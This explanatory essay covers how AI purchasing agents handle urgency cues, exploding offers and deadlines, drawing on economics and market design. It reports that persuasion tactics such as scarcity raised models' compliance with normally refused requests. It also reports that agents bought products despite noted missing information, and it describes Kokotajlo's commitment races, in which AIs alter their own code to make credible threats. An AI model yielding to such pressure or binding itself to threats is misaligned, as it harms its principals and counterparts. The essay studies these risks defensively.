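Most of these tests used claims about stock, which give the buyer no definite deadline. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* nevertheless treats urgency and scarcity as closely related, because urgency is a shortage of time and a shortage of goods can make people rush. Its example is the panic-buying of toilet rolls during the COVID-19 pandemic.

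A low-stock claim may contain useful information for a software agent. It could mean that the product is popular, or that the seller can't fill a large order. A firm that needs 1,000 valves has good reason to avoid a supplier with only a few left, so an agent that avoids low-stock products isn't necessarily making a mistake.

A one-hour limit should hardly matter to an agent that can compare two web pages in a minute. If "available only for the next hour" changes its choice, the wording is probably the cause. A 20-second limit, by contrast, can stop the agent from finishing its work. None of these shopping experiments enforced a limit, so they measured only the effect of the wording.

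### Models that reason

Among OpenAI's models, those trained to reason at length seem to be swayed by sales messages mainly when products are otherwise equal. In ABxLab, the messages influenced o3 and GPT-5 much less than GPT-4.1 when the products differed in price and rating, but all three models responded similarly when the products were equal on both. Among Google's models, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length, was as easy to influence as the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash when the products differed.

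The comparison is imperfect because every agent in ABxLab had to write some reasoning before it acted, while Buecheler and colleagues told models to answer only "Left" or "Right". If reasoning limits the effect of an urgency cue, a real deadline could make the cue more effective by leaving less time to reason. These experiments did not test an urgency cue combined with a real deadline.

### Claims made when there is nothing to compare

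Urgency cues may work better when a model must accept or refuse a single request. Meincke and co-authors, as summarised by Buecheler and colleagues, tested whether persuasion techniques could get models to comply with requests they would normally refuse. Across 126,000 conversations with three leading models, seven techniques raised the share of requests that the models at least partly fulfilled from 35.3% to 51.3%. Scarcity was one of the techniques that significantly increased compliance on its own.

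Deciding whether to comply with an objectionable request is very different from choosing headphones. In the shopping tests, the agent had to choose one of the products, and it could weigh a low-stock claim against the prices and ratings on the same screen. When a user asks for something a model should refuse, the model has to weigh the request against its training to refuse.

An exploding offer resembles both situations because the agent is making a purchase, so price matters, but the offer arrives in a conversation and the agent may not see the alternatives. Sehgal and colleagues found that urgency reminders greatly increased the number of deals in the hiring negotiations described earlier, where each agent also faced a single counterpart. The low value of scarcity claims in side-by-side tests may therefore understate their effect on an agent that hasn't yet found an alternative.

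*CAVEAT* provides some evidence against this, because its agents had to search for alternatives themselves. When it combined scarcity cues with claims of popularity, GPT-5.6 Sol still bought the best product in 59 of 60 attempts, and the single miss could easily be chance. Drip pricing, which reveals part of the price late, cut the figure to 50 of 60. But agents in that shop could still find alternatives by searching, and an agent that must answer a supplier in 20 seconds may not have time to do so.

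### When an agent should slow down

In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked fifteen people to imagine that an AI agent was shopping for them and to decide whether it should buy each product automatically, ask first or leave it. People were more cautious when the seller claimed scarcity and there was little evidence that the product was suitable. This is sensible because a buyer who knows little about a product has more to learn by waiting, and a seller with a poor product has more reason to keep the buyer from waiting.

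Shimizu and colleagues also tested 16 models without urgency, and many still bought too readily. Some went ahead when the product was a poor match, or when they had reported that important information was missing. In one test, the product was a good match at a normal price but came from a new seller with no ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro never went ahead, and two Gemini 2.5 models did so about a quarter of the time. The models that went ahead most often did so in 93% to 100% of cases, so an attacker would have little need to use a countdown on them.

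The instructions probably contributed to this. The agents were told that the user did not want unnecessary interruptions and that only recommending a product would leave the task unfinished. Many principals will want to give similar instructions, since an agent that asks about every purchase saves them little time.

Changing an agent's instructions can make it much harder to influence. Cherep and colleagues told six models that the user did not trust expert recommendations, and this almost eliminated their effect. When the instructions said that the user valued experts highly, the agents followed the recommendations almost every time and largely ignored price and rating. Telling an agent to disregard claims of urgency might work just as well, but it could also make the agent ignore a real deadline.

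## Refusing by default and other policies an agent can adopt

An agent that ignores every claim of urgency will miss some real deadlines. A narrower policy is to refuse any offer that expires before the agent can finish checking it, however it is worded. Refusing is the worse default if good and bad sellers set the same deadlines, as the earlier example assumed. In that example, 70% of offers are good (a gain of 10) and 30% are bad (a loss of 20), so accepting unchecked offers gains 1 on average and refusing them gains nothing.

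Sellers with bad offers are probably more likely to set short deadlines, since they have more to lose if the agent checks the offer. Robinson (1995) argues in *Defusing the Exploding Offer* that an exploding offer is almost always a sign of weakness. The party making the offer may suspect that competitors have better terms, or may be short of time or money.

### The odds behind a short deadline

Suppose all bad sellers and a quarter of good ones set deadlines too short for the agent to check the offer. Of every 1,000 offers, 300 are then bad and hurried, 175 are good and hurried, and 525 are good and leave plenty of time. A hurried offer is therefore bad 63% of the time (300 out of 475).

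An agent that refuses hurried offers and accepts the rest gains 10 on each of 525 offers, or 5.25 on average over all 1,000. An agent that accepts everything still averages 1.0. Averaged over the same 1,000 offers, refusing the hurried ones gives up 1.75 from good deals and avoids a loss of 6 from bad ones.

The result depends on how many good sellers also hurry their buyers:

| Good sellers who set short deadlines | Chance that a hurried offer is bad | Average gain from refusing hurried offers | Average gain from accepting everything |
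|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| A quarter | 63% | 5.25 | 1.0 |
| Half | 46% | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Three-quarters | 36% | 1.75 | 1.0 |
| Six in seven | 33% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All | 30% | 0 | 1.0 |

If all bad sellers use short deadlines, accepting a hurried offer is better than refusing only when more than six in seven good sellers use them too. When half of the good sellers do, a hurried offer is more likely to be good than bad, but refusing is still better because a bad offer loses twice what a good one gains. If only some bad sellers use short deadlines, accepting is better when good sellers use them more than six-sevenths as often as bad ones. A principal can estimate both rates from its past purchases.

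However, the deadline may have nothing to do with quality. Li and Zhao (2024) find in *Acceptance Deadlines and Job Offer Design* that a longer deadline makes an employer more likely to hire candidates with good outside options and less likely to hire those with poor ones. By the same logic, a seller with excellent goods might hurry a buyer because it thinks the buyer has few alternatives. If good sellers hurry buyers as often as bad ones do, the agent learns nothing about quality from the deadline, and the original odds still apply.

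### How sellers respond

If enough buyers refuse hurried offers, good sellers have a reason to allow more time. Suppose a seller cannot tell which buyers refuse, and every buyer checks 40-second offers with 90% accuracy. A good seller that allows 40 seconds makes a sale 90% of the time. If it allows only 5 seconds, it sells to everyone except the buyers who refuse hurried offers, so it sells more often by allowing 40 once those buyers make up more than 10% of the total.

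A bad seller that gives buyers 40 seconds to decide makes a sale only 10% of the time, so it will keep using short deadlines until more than 90% of buyers refuse them. Most good sellers that could wait stop using short deadlines before refusals reach that level. Refusals therefore make a short deadline better evidence of a bad offer.

If nearly all buyers refuse, the bad sellers switch to longer deadlines too, so the agent can no longer accept unhurried offers without checking them. If the quarter of good sellers in the example have real deadlines and can't switch, the agent averages 3.1 after waiting costs when it checks every unhurried offer and refuses the others. If all sellers allow enough time, it averages 4.5, the same as in the earlier example without deadlines.

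In the first case, the only hurried offers left are good ones, but an agent that started accepting them all would bring the bad sellers back. It could accept just under one in ten at random without attracting them, because a bad seller would still prefer its 10% chance of passing a check. This would gain the agent less than 0.2 per offer on average, so a flat refusal loses little, and it is easier to explain to a seller.

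### Preparing a price in advance

If the purchasing agent refused every hurried offer by default, it would turn down a good quote of $8.90 as well as the bad one of $9.60. It can avoid this by working out its reservation value before talks begin. If it asks the usual supplier for a price overnight and does its 3,000 tokens of reasoning then, it only has to compare two numbers when the quote arrives, so it can refuse $9.60 or accept $8.90 within about 3 seconds.

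Preparing prices for 500 items would cost $15 a night at 3 cents of reasoning per item, although the firm might buy only a few of them. The prepared prices also go out of date. If the usual supplier's price can move by 10 cents a valve in a day, the agent should keep a margin and accept a hurried quote only at $9.20 or less. It can refuse anything above $9.40 and use whatever time it has to reason about quotes in between.

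A reservation value doesn't protect the agent from a penalty clause it hasn't had time to read. The agent could insist on its own standard contract for any purchase it makes in a hurry, so that it only has to check the price and delivery date. Suppliers that insist on their own terms would then have to give it time to read them.

Preparation also lets the agent offer speed to a seller that values it. On a Japanese online marketplace, buyers often promise to pay immediately when they ask for a discount. *Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining* (2026) reports that sellers were 26.8 percentage points more likely to accept an offer with such a promise than one for the same discount without it. Buyers who make the promise may differ in other ways, so the promise may not explain the whole gap. Still, a purchasing agent that has already worked out what it will pay could reasonably ask for a discount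 in return for paying at once.

### Asking for more time

Many sellers back down when a buyer asks. In Pan and Zhao's experiment, about six in seven of the deadlines sellers announced were false. Pan and Zhao also note that employers often extend an exploding job offer when a candidate hesitates, and that several careers websites advise candidates to negotiate for time.

Robinson recommends saying when you will answer by and why you need until then. In one of his examples, a dealer offers a car buyer $500 off for signing that day, and the buyer asks the dealer to hold the offer until nine on Monday morning. If the dealer needs the sale for this month's quota, the two can date the agreement that day and make it conditional on the buyer confirming on Monday. The buyer risks little by asking, because if the dealer refuses, he still has the same choice as before.

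That holds for an agent with 20 seconds only if it asks immediately. If it reasons for 15 seconds first, there is almost no time left for an answer. How the agent explains the request also matters. "My principal is waiting for another quote" reveals less than "I need 47 seconds to evaluate this", though the agent should give only reasons that are true.

A seller's reply to a request for more time can help indicate whether the offer is good. Suppose 80% of the sellers with good offers and short deadlines agree to wait, but only 20% of those with bad offers do. Then 200 of the 475 hurried offers in the example stay open, and 140 of those are good. Checking these 200 with 90% accuracy raises the average gain per offer, after waiting costs, from 5.25 to 6.15. Of the sellers who refuse to wait, 87% have a bad offer.

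Bad sellers will learn to agree to wait, though. If the agent refuses hurried offers by default, a bad seller that won't wait sells nothing, while one that waits has a 10% chance of passing the check. If every seller agrees, the agent learns nothing from the reply but still gets time to check the offer. Asking then adds 0.4 to the average gain and takes only one message.

Robinson suggests a more aggressive tactic for when reasoning with the offerer fails. The recipient accepts "provisionally", on a condition that cannot be settled before the deadline. For example, a student with a job offer that expires at once might accept it provided that a meeting with the future boss goes well. When the two sides are still talking after the deadline, the threat to withdraw the offer loses its force.

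He would be fully comfortable with this tactic only when the other side is behaving unethically and won't listen to reason, the recipient really wants the deal, and there are real questions to settle. He warns strongly against using it routinely. A program would tend to use the tactic on every offer, and could tie up goods much as Muse did by repeatedly renewing its reservations. A seller's software might also drop the condition and record a plain acceptance.

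### Fees, spending limits and human approval

An agent could pay the seller to hold the offer. Armstrong and Zhou study deposits as a way for sellers to discourage search, but a buyer that would otherwise have to refuse may gain from paying one. In the example, having 40 seconds to check a hurried offer is worth about 0.85 to the agent after waiting costs, so it should pay any fee below that.

An agent known to pay such fees gives every seller a reason to set a short deadline. A seller with nothing worth buying could profit from the fees alone. Paying only suppliers that the principal has bought from before would reduce this risk.

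Spending limits reduce the damage from a bad decision but don't improve the decision. If the principal lets its agent spend $1,000 on unchecked offers, the agent can buy 104 valves at $9.60 and lose about $31, compared with $300 on the full order. But a supplier can send ten small offers in a row, so the limit has to cover all the unchecked purchases in a day rather than each purchase.

Human approval takes too long for a 20-second deadline, so an agent that escalates a hurried offer still needs a default action. Approval is also expensive for small purchases. Five minutes of a manager's time at $60 an hour costs $5, which is reasonable for a $9,600 order but not for a $20 one. An attacker can also send so many urgent offers that the manager starts approving them unread. The agent may do better to refuse on its own and send the manager a daily list of the offers it let lapse. If good offers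 keep appearing on the list, the manager can relax the rules.

### A slow model that prepares a fast one

A prepared price is a simple case of slow reasoning that a fast agent uses later. In October 2026, Pan and colleagues developed a more ambitious version called Two-Timescale Offline Recursive Self-Improvement (TORSI). They used it to have GPT-6.1-sol write instructions for the much faster Jev, and tested it on RealtimeBench, a set of 180 tasks across the six kinds of video game described earlier.

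In each round, GPT-6.1-sol studies Jev's mistakes, practises in paused or slowed games and drafts instructions, such as to keep an escape route in Snake instead of chasing food into a dead end. Jev then tries the draft at its normal speed, and GPT-6.1-sol revises it. Finally, the researchers test the result on a separate set of tasks and keep it only if Jev scores higher than before.

Practice helped Jev more than written advice alone. When GPT-6.1-sol wrote instructions just from reading about Jev's failures, Jev averaged 13.1 out of 100 on new tasks, no better than the 13.5 it got without help. After one round in which both models practiced, the average rose to 19.4. Practice by only one of them helped little, although the amount of practice also differed between these versions. The second round improved Jev's play in four kinds of game, but the new instructions for the other two failed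 the test, so Jev kept the earlier ones.

The instructions raised Jev's score to 24.2. GPT-6.1-sol averages about 44 on the same tasks when the games wait for it, so the instructions closed roughly a third of the gap between the fast model under time pressure and the slow model without it. The two rounds cost about $24 for all six kinds of game. After that, Jev cost about 1 cent per task to run, compared with 51 cents for GPT-6.1-sol.

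This suggests that if a strong model writes a purchasing agent's buying rules, the principal should test them in simulated negotiations at full speed and discard any that don't help on new cases. The principal should repeat the test whenever it changes the fast model. Jev's instructions doubled the average score of one other model, StartLux 4B, but made the larger StartLux 27B worse at two of the games.

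A supplier is harder to prepare for than a game of Snake because it can study the agent, sending slightly different offers until it finds one that the rules handle badly. The principal then has to use its own records to find that weakness in the rules and correct it before the supplier has exploited it many times.

### Refusals that sellers can see

If sellers cannot recognise the agents that refuse, bad sellers keep setting short deadlines until nine buyers in ten refuse. An agent that announces its policy doesn't have to wait for other buyers to refuse too. A seller that believes the announcement knows that this agent will not buy in a hurry, and can only gain by giving it more time.

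Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explains why giving up the freedom to concede can help a bargainer. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If the buyer just claims that $16,000 is the limit, the seller has no reason to believe it. But if the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 "but not a cent more" and can't meet again for months, the seller has to take the $16,000 or lose the sale. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, similarly note that a commitment to reject proposals can force concessions from an opponent who would otherwise have the advantage.

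A policy of refusing hurried offers needs less binding than this. When 63% of such offers are bad, a sensible agent would refuse them anyway, so a seller has good reason to believe that it will. The seller has less reason to believe this when the agent can see that a hurried offer is good. If the price is $9.20 and the reservation value is $9.30, refusing costs the principal $100 on the order, and the seller may bet that the agent will make an exception.

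An agent can rule out exceptions by giving someone else control of the money. For example, its payment service could refuse to pay for anything until a minute after the offer arrived. Schelling gives similar examples, including time locks on bank vaults and trucks with signs saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and locks. The arrangement works only if the seller knows about it before setting the deadline, because a seller that finds out afterwards may already have committed to withdrawing the offer.

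The principal can undermine the commitment by agreeing to relax it. In Schelling's analysis, a buyer who has promised a third party to pay no more than a certain price is still vulnerable if the seller can persuade that third party to release him. Similarly, if a manager can be reached by phone and will lift the limit, the supplier can pressure the manager.

Reputation can also make the policy believable. A negotiator with many other deals to protect can credibly refuse to concede in this one if others would hear about it. Agents that run on the same software could share such a reputation. If thousands of them refuse hurried offers, a seller that has met a few can predict how the rest will respond. But if one makes an exception, the seller may try the same approach on all of them.

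### Committing before thinking

If visible commitments are so useful, agents may rush to make them. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this rush could lead agents to commit before they have thought properly. The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and disregard how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others whenever it expects them to give in, and will give in to any threat it finds credible. Whoever commits first therefore controls what the other does. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

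Thinking longer can be a disadvantage in such a race, because an agent that is still thinking may learn of the other side's commitment before making its own, and then its best choice is to give way. Coming first therefore depends on what each agent knows when it commits, not strictly on the clock. Each agent would benefit if all of them thought more before committing, but each also has a reason to commit early. If two agents commit early without knowing of each other's commitments, they may both be locked into a conflict.

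*The Commitment Races problem* gives an example of two advanced AIs that each resolve to punish bullies. One thinks a fair deal maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other thinks each side should get the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they end up at war.

One objection is that a capable AI would see this coming and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early discourages the thinking that would reveal the problem. Another objection is that serious threats are rare among people. But an AI could bind itself more easily by changing its own code, might find it easier to prove that it had done so, and might care less about its reputation. Kokotajlo presents all this tentatively, and accepts that reputation usually matters more than a quick threat when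 the stakes are low. An order of valves from a regular supplier is one such low-stakes case.

An agent can also make an early commitment unprofitable by accepting the resulting offer only some of the time. Suppose the supplier's cost is $8.50 a valve and the agent's reservation value is $9.30, so an even split would give each side 40 cents. The supplier commits early to a price of $9.20, which would earn it 70 cents. If the agent accepts with a probability slightly below four-sevenths, the supplier earns slightly less than 40 cents on average and would have done better to ask for the even split.

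For this reply to work, the agent must know the supplier's costs, the supplier must expect the reply, and both must agree on what is fair. A supplier that believes $9.20 is fair won't lower its price in response to refusals, so about three in seven deals will fail. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) proposed that agents could avoid each other's influence by not simulating one another until they had committed. Within days its author reported a possibly fatal flaw, and now suggests only that the proposal might keep a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster.

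Committing to take a minute over each offer is much safer than committing to a price, because two agents that both insist on a minute only trade more slowly, while insisting on different prices may prevent them from ever reaching a deal. An agent can also make this commitment before thinking about the offer, the counterpart or the fair price. But if the seller has bound itself to a 20-second limit, both may lose a deal they wanted.

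### When refusing goes wrong

Refusing by default gives up bargains. In the example, 175 of every 1,000 offers are good ones that the agent never checks, and some of them come from sellers who can't wait, such as the fishmonger at closing time. The agent can recover part of this loss by accepting hurried offers from some known suppliers without checking them. With these payoffs, this is worthwhile whenever more than two-thirds of a supplier's hurried offers turn out to be good. If 95% of them do, accepting one gains 8.5 on average.

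A dishonest supplier could earn the agent's trust with ten small honest deals and then offer a large bad one. The agent should therefore limit each hurried purchase to a modest multiple of the value the supplier has already delivered satisfactorily. A right to cancel after accepting would also reduce the risk.

Refusing doesn't discourage short deadlines from a seller that doesn't need the slow agent's business. A seller with ten buyers for one item can set a two-second deadline and let the slow ones drop out. It may prefer buyers that answer quickly, or buyers that don't compare prices. If most good sellers behave this way, the bottom rows of the table apply, and an agent that always refuses gets nothing. The agent then needs a prepared price or a faster model. Without either, it may do better to accept.

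Attackers may also learn the policy and make offers that only just satisfy it. *Ultimatum Deadlines* (Tang, Bearden and Tsetlin, 2009) studies a responder that looks for other offers before a deadline. The responder should reject any offer with a deadline shorter than a certain minimum, and a proposer that knows as much as the responder should set exactly that minimum. A proposer that is unsure of the minimum should usually allow more time. In the paper's experiment, the responders' minimum was about right on average, but the proposers tended to set deadlines that were too short.

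If an agent would choose to think for 40 seconds and refuses any shorter deadline, a seller who discovers this minimum can do it little harm, because a 40-second deadline gives it all the time it wants. If it accepts 20-second deadlines to avoid losing bargains, sellers will learn to allow only 20 seconds, and its average gain in the earlier example falls from 4.5 to 3.8. It could announce a minimum of one minute, which gives it some spare time and hides its exact latency. But a seller could make the contract so complicated that a minute is too short, so the agent should refuse whenever it hasn't finished checking the contract, even if it has had the full minute.

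The same problem arises with price, because a supplier that knows the $9.30 reservation value can ask for nearly all of it. To keep more of the gain, the principal can set a lower limit for hurried purchases. Suppose the supplier's cost is equally likely to be anything from $8.50 to $9.50, and the supplier charges the full limit whenever that covers its cost. With a limit of L dollars, the average gain per valve is

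(9.30 − L) × (L − 8.50).

The agent's average gain is highest, at 16 cents a valve, when L is $8.90. The lower limit makes 40% of suppliers walk away, although their costs were below $9.30 and both sides could have gained from a deal. The limit also works only if the agent really can't go above $8.90, as with the house buyer whose board won't meet for months.

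## Market rules that remove the gain from speed

An agent that refuses hurried offers loses some bargains to buyers that accept them. It could avoid that loss if a rule stopped all sellers from hurrying buyers, or made hurrying pointless. Job markets and stock exchanges have tried such rules for decades. Some rules let buyers back out of offers they accepted too soon, and others change the timing so that there is no advantage in arriving first.

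### Job offers that expired during the phone call

*Jumping the Gun* (Roth and Xing, 1994) describes several dozen markets, mostly for newly qualified professionals, in which hiring kept moving earlier. An employer that hires slightly earlier than its rivals has more candidates to choose from, so its rivals move earlier too. Economists call this unraveling. By 1944, American medical students were arranging their first hospital jobs two years before graduation, when hospitals had little idea how good the students would be.

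From 1945, medical schools helped enforce a common date by withholding information about students until that date. Hospitals began to compete by giving students less time to answer. In 1945 they agreed to keep offers open for ten days, but by 1949 they considered even 12 hours too long and set no minimum. In 1952 the market adopted a central matching system, in which students and hospitals rank each other and a fixed procedure assigns the jobs. Hospitals don't make offers directly to students in this system, so they can't make exploding offers.

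Federal judges hiring law clerks had the same trouble. An "exploding offer" once gave a student perhaps an hour to decide, but by the early 1990s the term meant an offer the student had to accept during the phone call. For 1990, most federal appeals circuits agreed to make no offers before May 1. The judges couldn't agree to give students 24 hours to answer, so they settled on one hour. A few judges called before the agreed noon start, which led students to phone the judges they preferred. In the District of Columbia, nearly all hiring was over by 12:15, and judges who gave students time to reflect did badly.

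A common starting time therefore doesn't help much unless offers also have to stay open. Some participants don't want such a rule. Judge Alex Kozinski defended early offers as "a very important bargaining tool" for judges who lacked the prestige or location of their rivals. A little-known supplier that would lose most comparisons with a famous competitor might defend quick deadlines for the same reason.

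### Letting people take back a yes

In *Market Culture*, Niederle and Roth (2009) tested whether the damage comes from the deadline or from the binding acceptance that follows it. In each of their experimental markets, five firms hired from six applicants. Firms had a quality from 1 to 5 and applicants from 1 to 6, and when a firm hired an applicant, each earned the product of the two numbers. The market ran for nine periods, and firms saw a score for each applicant in periods 1, 4 and 7. The total of the three scores determined the applicants' ranking, so a firm that hired before period 7 did not yet know the final ranking.

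Niederle and Roth compared three sets of rules. Under one, firms could make exploding offers and acceptance was binding. Under another, every offer stayed open until the applicant answered or the market ended. Under the last, firms could make exploding offers, but an applicant could abandon an accepted offer for a better one by paying 1 point, which was always less than the gain from moving. Students played 20 markets in a row in each of 19 sessions. These are the results from the last five markets of each session, when the players had experience:

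| | Exploding offers, binding acceptance | Open offers only | Exploding offers, reversible acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets where the first lasting acceptance came after one score | 71% | 0% | 30% |
| Markets where it came after all three scores | 0% | 77% | 60% |
| Two best firms' final offers made after all three scores | about 20% | 88% | 90% |
| Total earnings, as a share of the maximum | 93% | 96% | 98% |
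| Firms and applicants who would both have preferred each other, pairs per market | 3 | about 1 | about 1 |

When applicants could change their minds, at least two-thirds of firms still made exploding offers, but the offers did much less harm. An applicant could accept an offer to secure the job and still consider offers from better firms. Under this rule, an attacker can still set a deadline but can't use it to make a buyer stop looking.

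The differences in total earnings look small, partly because assigning applicants at random would already have achieved 75%. The last two rows leave out one session with reversible acceptance, in which an applicant never accepted an offer. With that session included, the gap in earnings between binding and reversible acceptance is only weakly significant.

The rules had a larger effect on who gained. With exploding offers and binding acceptance, the best firm earned about 16% less than with open offers, and the second-worst firm earned 45% more. The best applicants also lost, while a mid-quality applicant gained. This helps explain why participants in a market may fail to agree on a reform even when it would raise their total earnings.

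Niederle and Roth advised the doctors who reformed the American market for gastroenterology trainees. Its central matching system had collapsed in the 1990s, and hiring had moved up to almost two years before the job began. Program directors wanted to bring the system back but feared that rivals would hire the best candidates first. The professional organizations therefore let applicants resign from a job they had already accepted and enter the match. In June 2006, 121 of 154 eligible programs took part, and they filled 98% of the positions they offered through the match.

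A right to back out is of little use to someone who is afraid to use it. Law students almost never break a promise to a federal judge, because the judge will still be there for the rest of their careers. An AI purchasing agent doesn't have that fear, but its principal may not want to cancel on a supplier the principal needs every week.

Exploding offers can also be useful when a seller has many buyers to approach and little time. Suppose a seller with one machine approaches 50 interested buyers one at a time. If each takes 47 seconds to decide, the seller can ask them all in 39 minutes. If each may hold the offer for an hour, asking them all could take more than two days. Medical employers faced this problem because they couldn't exceed their approved number of trainees, so they had to wait for a refusal before making the next offer.

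### The April 15 resolution

American graduate schools use a simpler arrangement. Under the Council of Graduate Schools' *April 15 Resolution* (2026), a student admitted for the autumn doesn't have to accept or decline an offer of financial support before April 15. Universities that sign the resolution agree that an earlier deadline would violate its intent. A student who accepts early can still withdraw.

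The version approved on April 10, 2026, makes withdrawal a little easier. Under the previous text, which the Council of Graduate Schools (2025) had renewed in October 2024, a student who changed their mind was expected to resign in writing. Under the new one, the student is encouraged to tell the program as a courtesy, but doesn't have to refuse formally until at least April 15. After that date, the student must withdraw in writing. The Council of Graduate Schools asked universities that had already signed to sign again, and the UW-Madison Graduate School reports in *Funding Offer Deadlines (April 15th Resolution)* that it has done so.

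Because the date is the same everywhere, students can compare several offers at once. A program gains little by demanding an answer in February if the student can accept and then leave in April. The arrangement suits graduate schools partly because most can cope with a few more or fewer students than they planned for, as Niederle and Roth point out. A valve manufacturer can similarly absorb a cancelled order for a standard part, but someone selling one used car can't promise it to three people and hope that two withdraw.

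The resolution is an agreement among universities, and it covers funding, not admission. A marketplace for agents could enforce a similar rule more strictly, because its software could prevent any acceptance from becoming final before the common date. It would also need to stop buyers from holding every offer at once. In the experiment with open offers, an applicant could hold only one at a time. That limit, or a small cancellation fee, would discourage an agent from reserving ten items as Muse did.

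### Races for an out-of-date price

A right to cancel doesn't help a buyer that loses the last item to a faster buyer. Stock exchanges have an extreme version of this problem. Most process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When news makes a posted price out of date, fast traders race to trade at the old price before the trader who posted it can change it.

Ordinary trading records show who won these races but not who lost. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained every message sent to the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. For the average share among the 100 largest companies, they found 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner usually beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the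 winner's message arrived slightly later than a loser's, but the exchange processed it first because of small random delays in its computers.

The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22% of trading volume in those shares, and six firms won 82% of the races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%, and that races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's share markets. The global figure is rough because it extrapolates from one exchange in 2015.

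Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held, for example, every tenth of a second. During each interval, the exchange collects sealed orders. It then finds a single price at which buyers want as much as sellers offer, and everyone who trades pays or receives that price.

Suppose three sellers in an auction each offer 1,000 valves, at minimum prices of $8.70, $8.90 and $9.20. Three buyers each want 1,000 and will pay up to $9.30, $9.00 and $8.60. At any price between $8.90 and $9.00, two sellers and two buyers are willing to trade, so the auction sets the price at the midpoint, $8.95. The purchasing agent that bid $9.30, the most it was willing to pay, saves 35 cents a valve, and the sellers never saw its limit while they could still change their own prices. It would have paid the same price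 if it had bid an hour earlier or a second before the close.

Batching reduces the value of speed because a fast agent's lead matters only if news arrives near the end of the interval between auctions. Suppose the interval has length τ, news arrives at a random moment within it, and the fast agent can respond δ sooner than a slow one. Only the fast agent can respond before the auction if the news arrives in a stretch of length δ near the end. The chance of this is δ/τ. If auctions are a tenth of a second apart and the lead is 10 millionths of a second, the chance is 1 in 10,000.

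Language-model agents need much longer auction intervals. If one agent responds in 2 seconds and another in 47, the 45-second gap would give the faster one an advantage in 15% of five-minute intervals, but in only 1.25% of one-hour intervals. When both respond in time, their prices are compared regardless of which came first.

### Speed bumps

An exchange can also keep continuous trading but briefly delay incoming orders. If the delay is the same for everyone, the fastest trader still arrives first. *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* (Aramian and Comerton-Forde, 2023) cites an experiment in which a delay for all orders didn't change how much participants spent on faster technology. A delay that didn't apply when traders cancelled their own posted prices reduced that spending by 20%.

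The German derivatives exchange Eurex introduced an uneven delay of this kind in June 2019. For options on French shares, it waits 3 milliseconds before processing any order that would trade at a posted price, which gives the trader who posted the price time to change it. Le Moign (2024), in *Securing Passive Liquidity*, compared trading before and after the delay was introduced. Across Eurex's French options, the gap between the best buying and selling prices fell by about 16% in the short term. For options that also trade on Euronext, a rival exchange with no delay, the gap on Eurex fell by 8.5% and the quantity available at the best price rose by 17%.

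Trading on Euronext improved too: the gap was 7% smaller, and 24% more was available at the best price. Le Moign suggests that fast traders moved there from Eurex and competed with one another. But an existing theoretical model had predicted that trading would get worse on the exchange without a delay, and options that traded only on Eurex showed no improvement except a fall in fast trading. So the delay may have caused less of the improvement than the first figures suggest. Aramian and Comerton-Forde also consider the evidence on whole markets inconclusive, because the exchanges with delays have mostly been small or have changed other rules at the same time.

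For AI agents, such a delay would protect a slow seller more than a slow buyer. Suppose a supplier's agent lists valves at $9.10, and the price of brass then jumps. A fast buyer can take the whole stock before the supplier's agent works out a new price. If the supplier's agent needs 20 seconds to do that, the marketplace has to hold purchases for at least that long, and a delay of 3 milliseconds would be too short to help.

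A better protection may be to tie the listed price to the price of brass by a formula, so that it changes without any reasoning. Similarly, the American exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 millionths of a second but immediately updates orders whose prices follow the market. But a formula only responds to what its designer anticipated, so this one would adjust to the price of brass but not to news that a rival's factory has closed.

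### A fixed window for proposals

A uniform price works for standard valves but not for restaurant meals or building work, where proposals differ in more than price. A marketplace can still collect proposals for a fixed time and deliver them together, so that a quick reply can't benefit from first-proposal bias. The marketplace should also shuffle the list, because some weaker models tend to choose whichever proposal is listed first.

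The right length depends on what waiting costs. Suppose an agent is ordering dinner for a customer who would pay 25 cents to avoid each minute of delay. One proposal arrives every minute. The meals are equally good, and each price is equally likely to be anywhere from $9 to $13.

| Window | Proposals | Average price of the cheapest | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | $11.00 | $0.25 | $11.25 |
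| 2 minutes | 2 | $10.33 | $0.50 | $10.83 |
| 3 minutes | 3 | $10.00 | $0.75 | $10.75 |
| 5 minutes | 5 | $9.67 | $1.25 | $10.92 |
| 10 minutes | 10 | $9.36 | $2.50 | $11.86 |

A three-minute window is best here, and a ten-minute window is worse than taking the first proposal. A much longer window makes sense for the valves, because a week's delay costs the firm about $200 on the order, or about $1.20 an hour, while choosing the cheapest of three quotes saves an average of $250 compared with taking the first.

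Waiting also costs sellers money, because they have to honor a quoted price while their own costs may change. If a valve's price typically moves by 10 cents in a day and the changes are random, it typically moves by about 2 cents in an hour. Sellers would raise their quotes to cover this risk, but by far less than 25 cents. For a good whose price can jump by several percent in a minute, a one-hour window could cost buyers more than it saves them.

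The agent also needs time to compare the proposals after they arrive. If every offer expires 20 seconds after the window closes, the deadline attack still works, only later. The rule should therefore set how long offers stay open after delivery. A marketplace could base this on how long its slower agents take to check a contract of similar length. This would be fairer to those agents than Sandholm and Vulkan's protocol, which awards everything to whichever side reports the later deadline.

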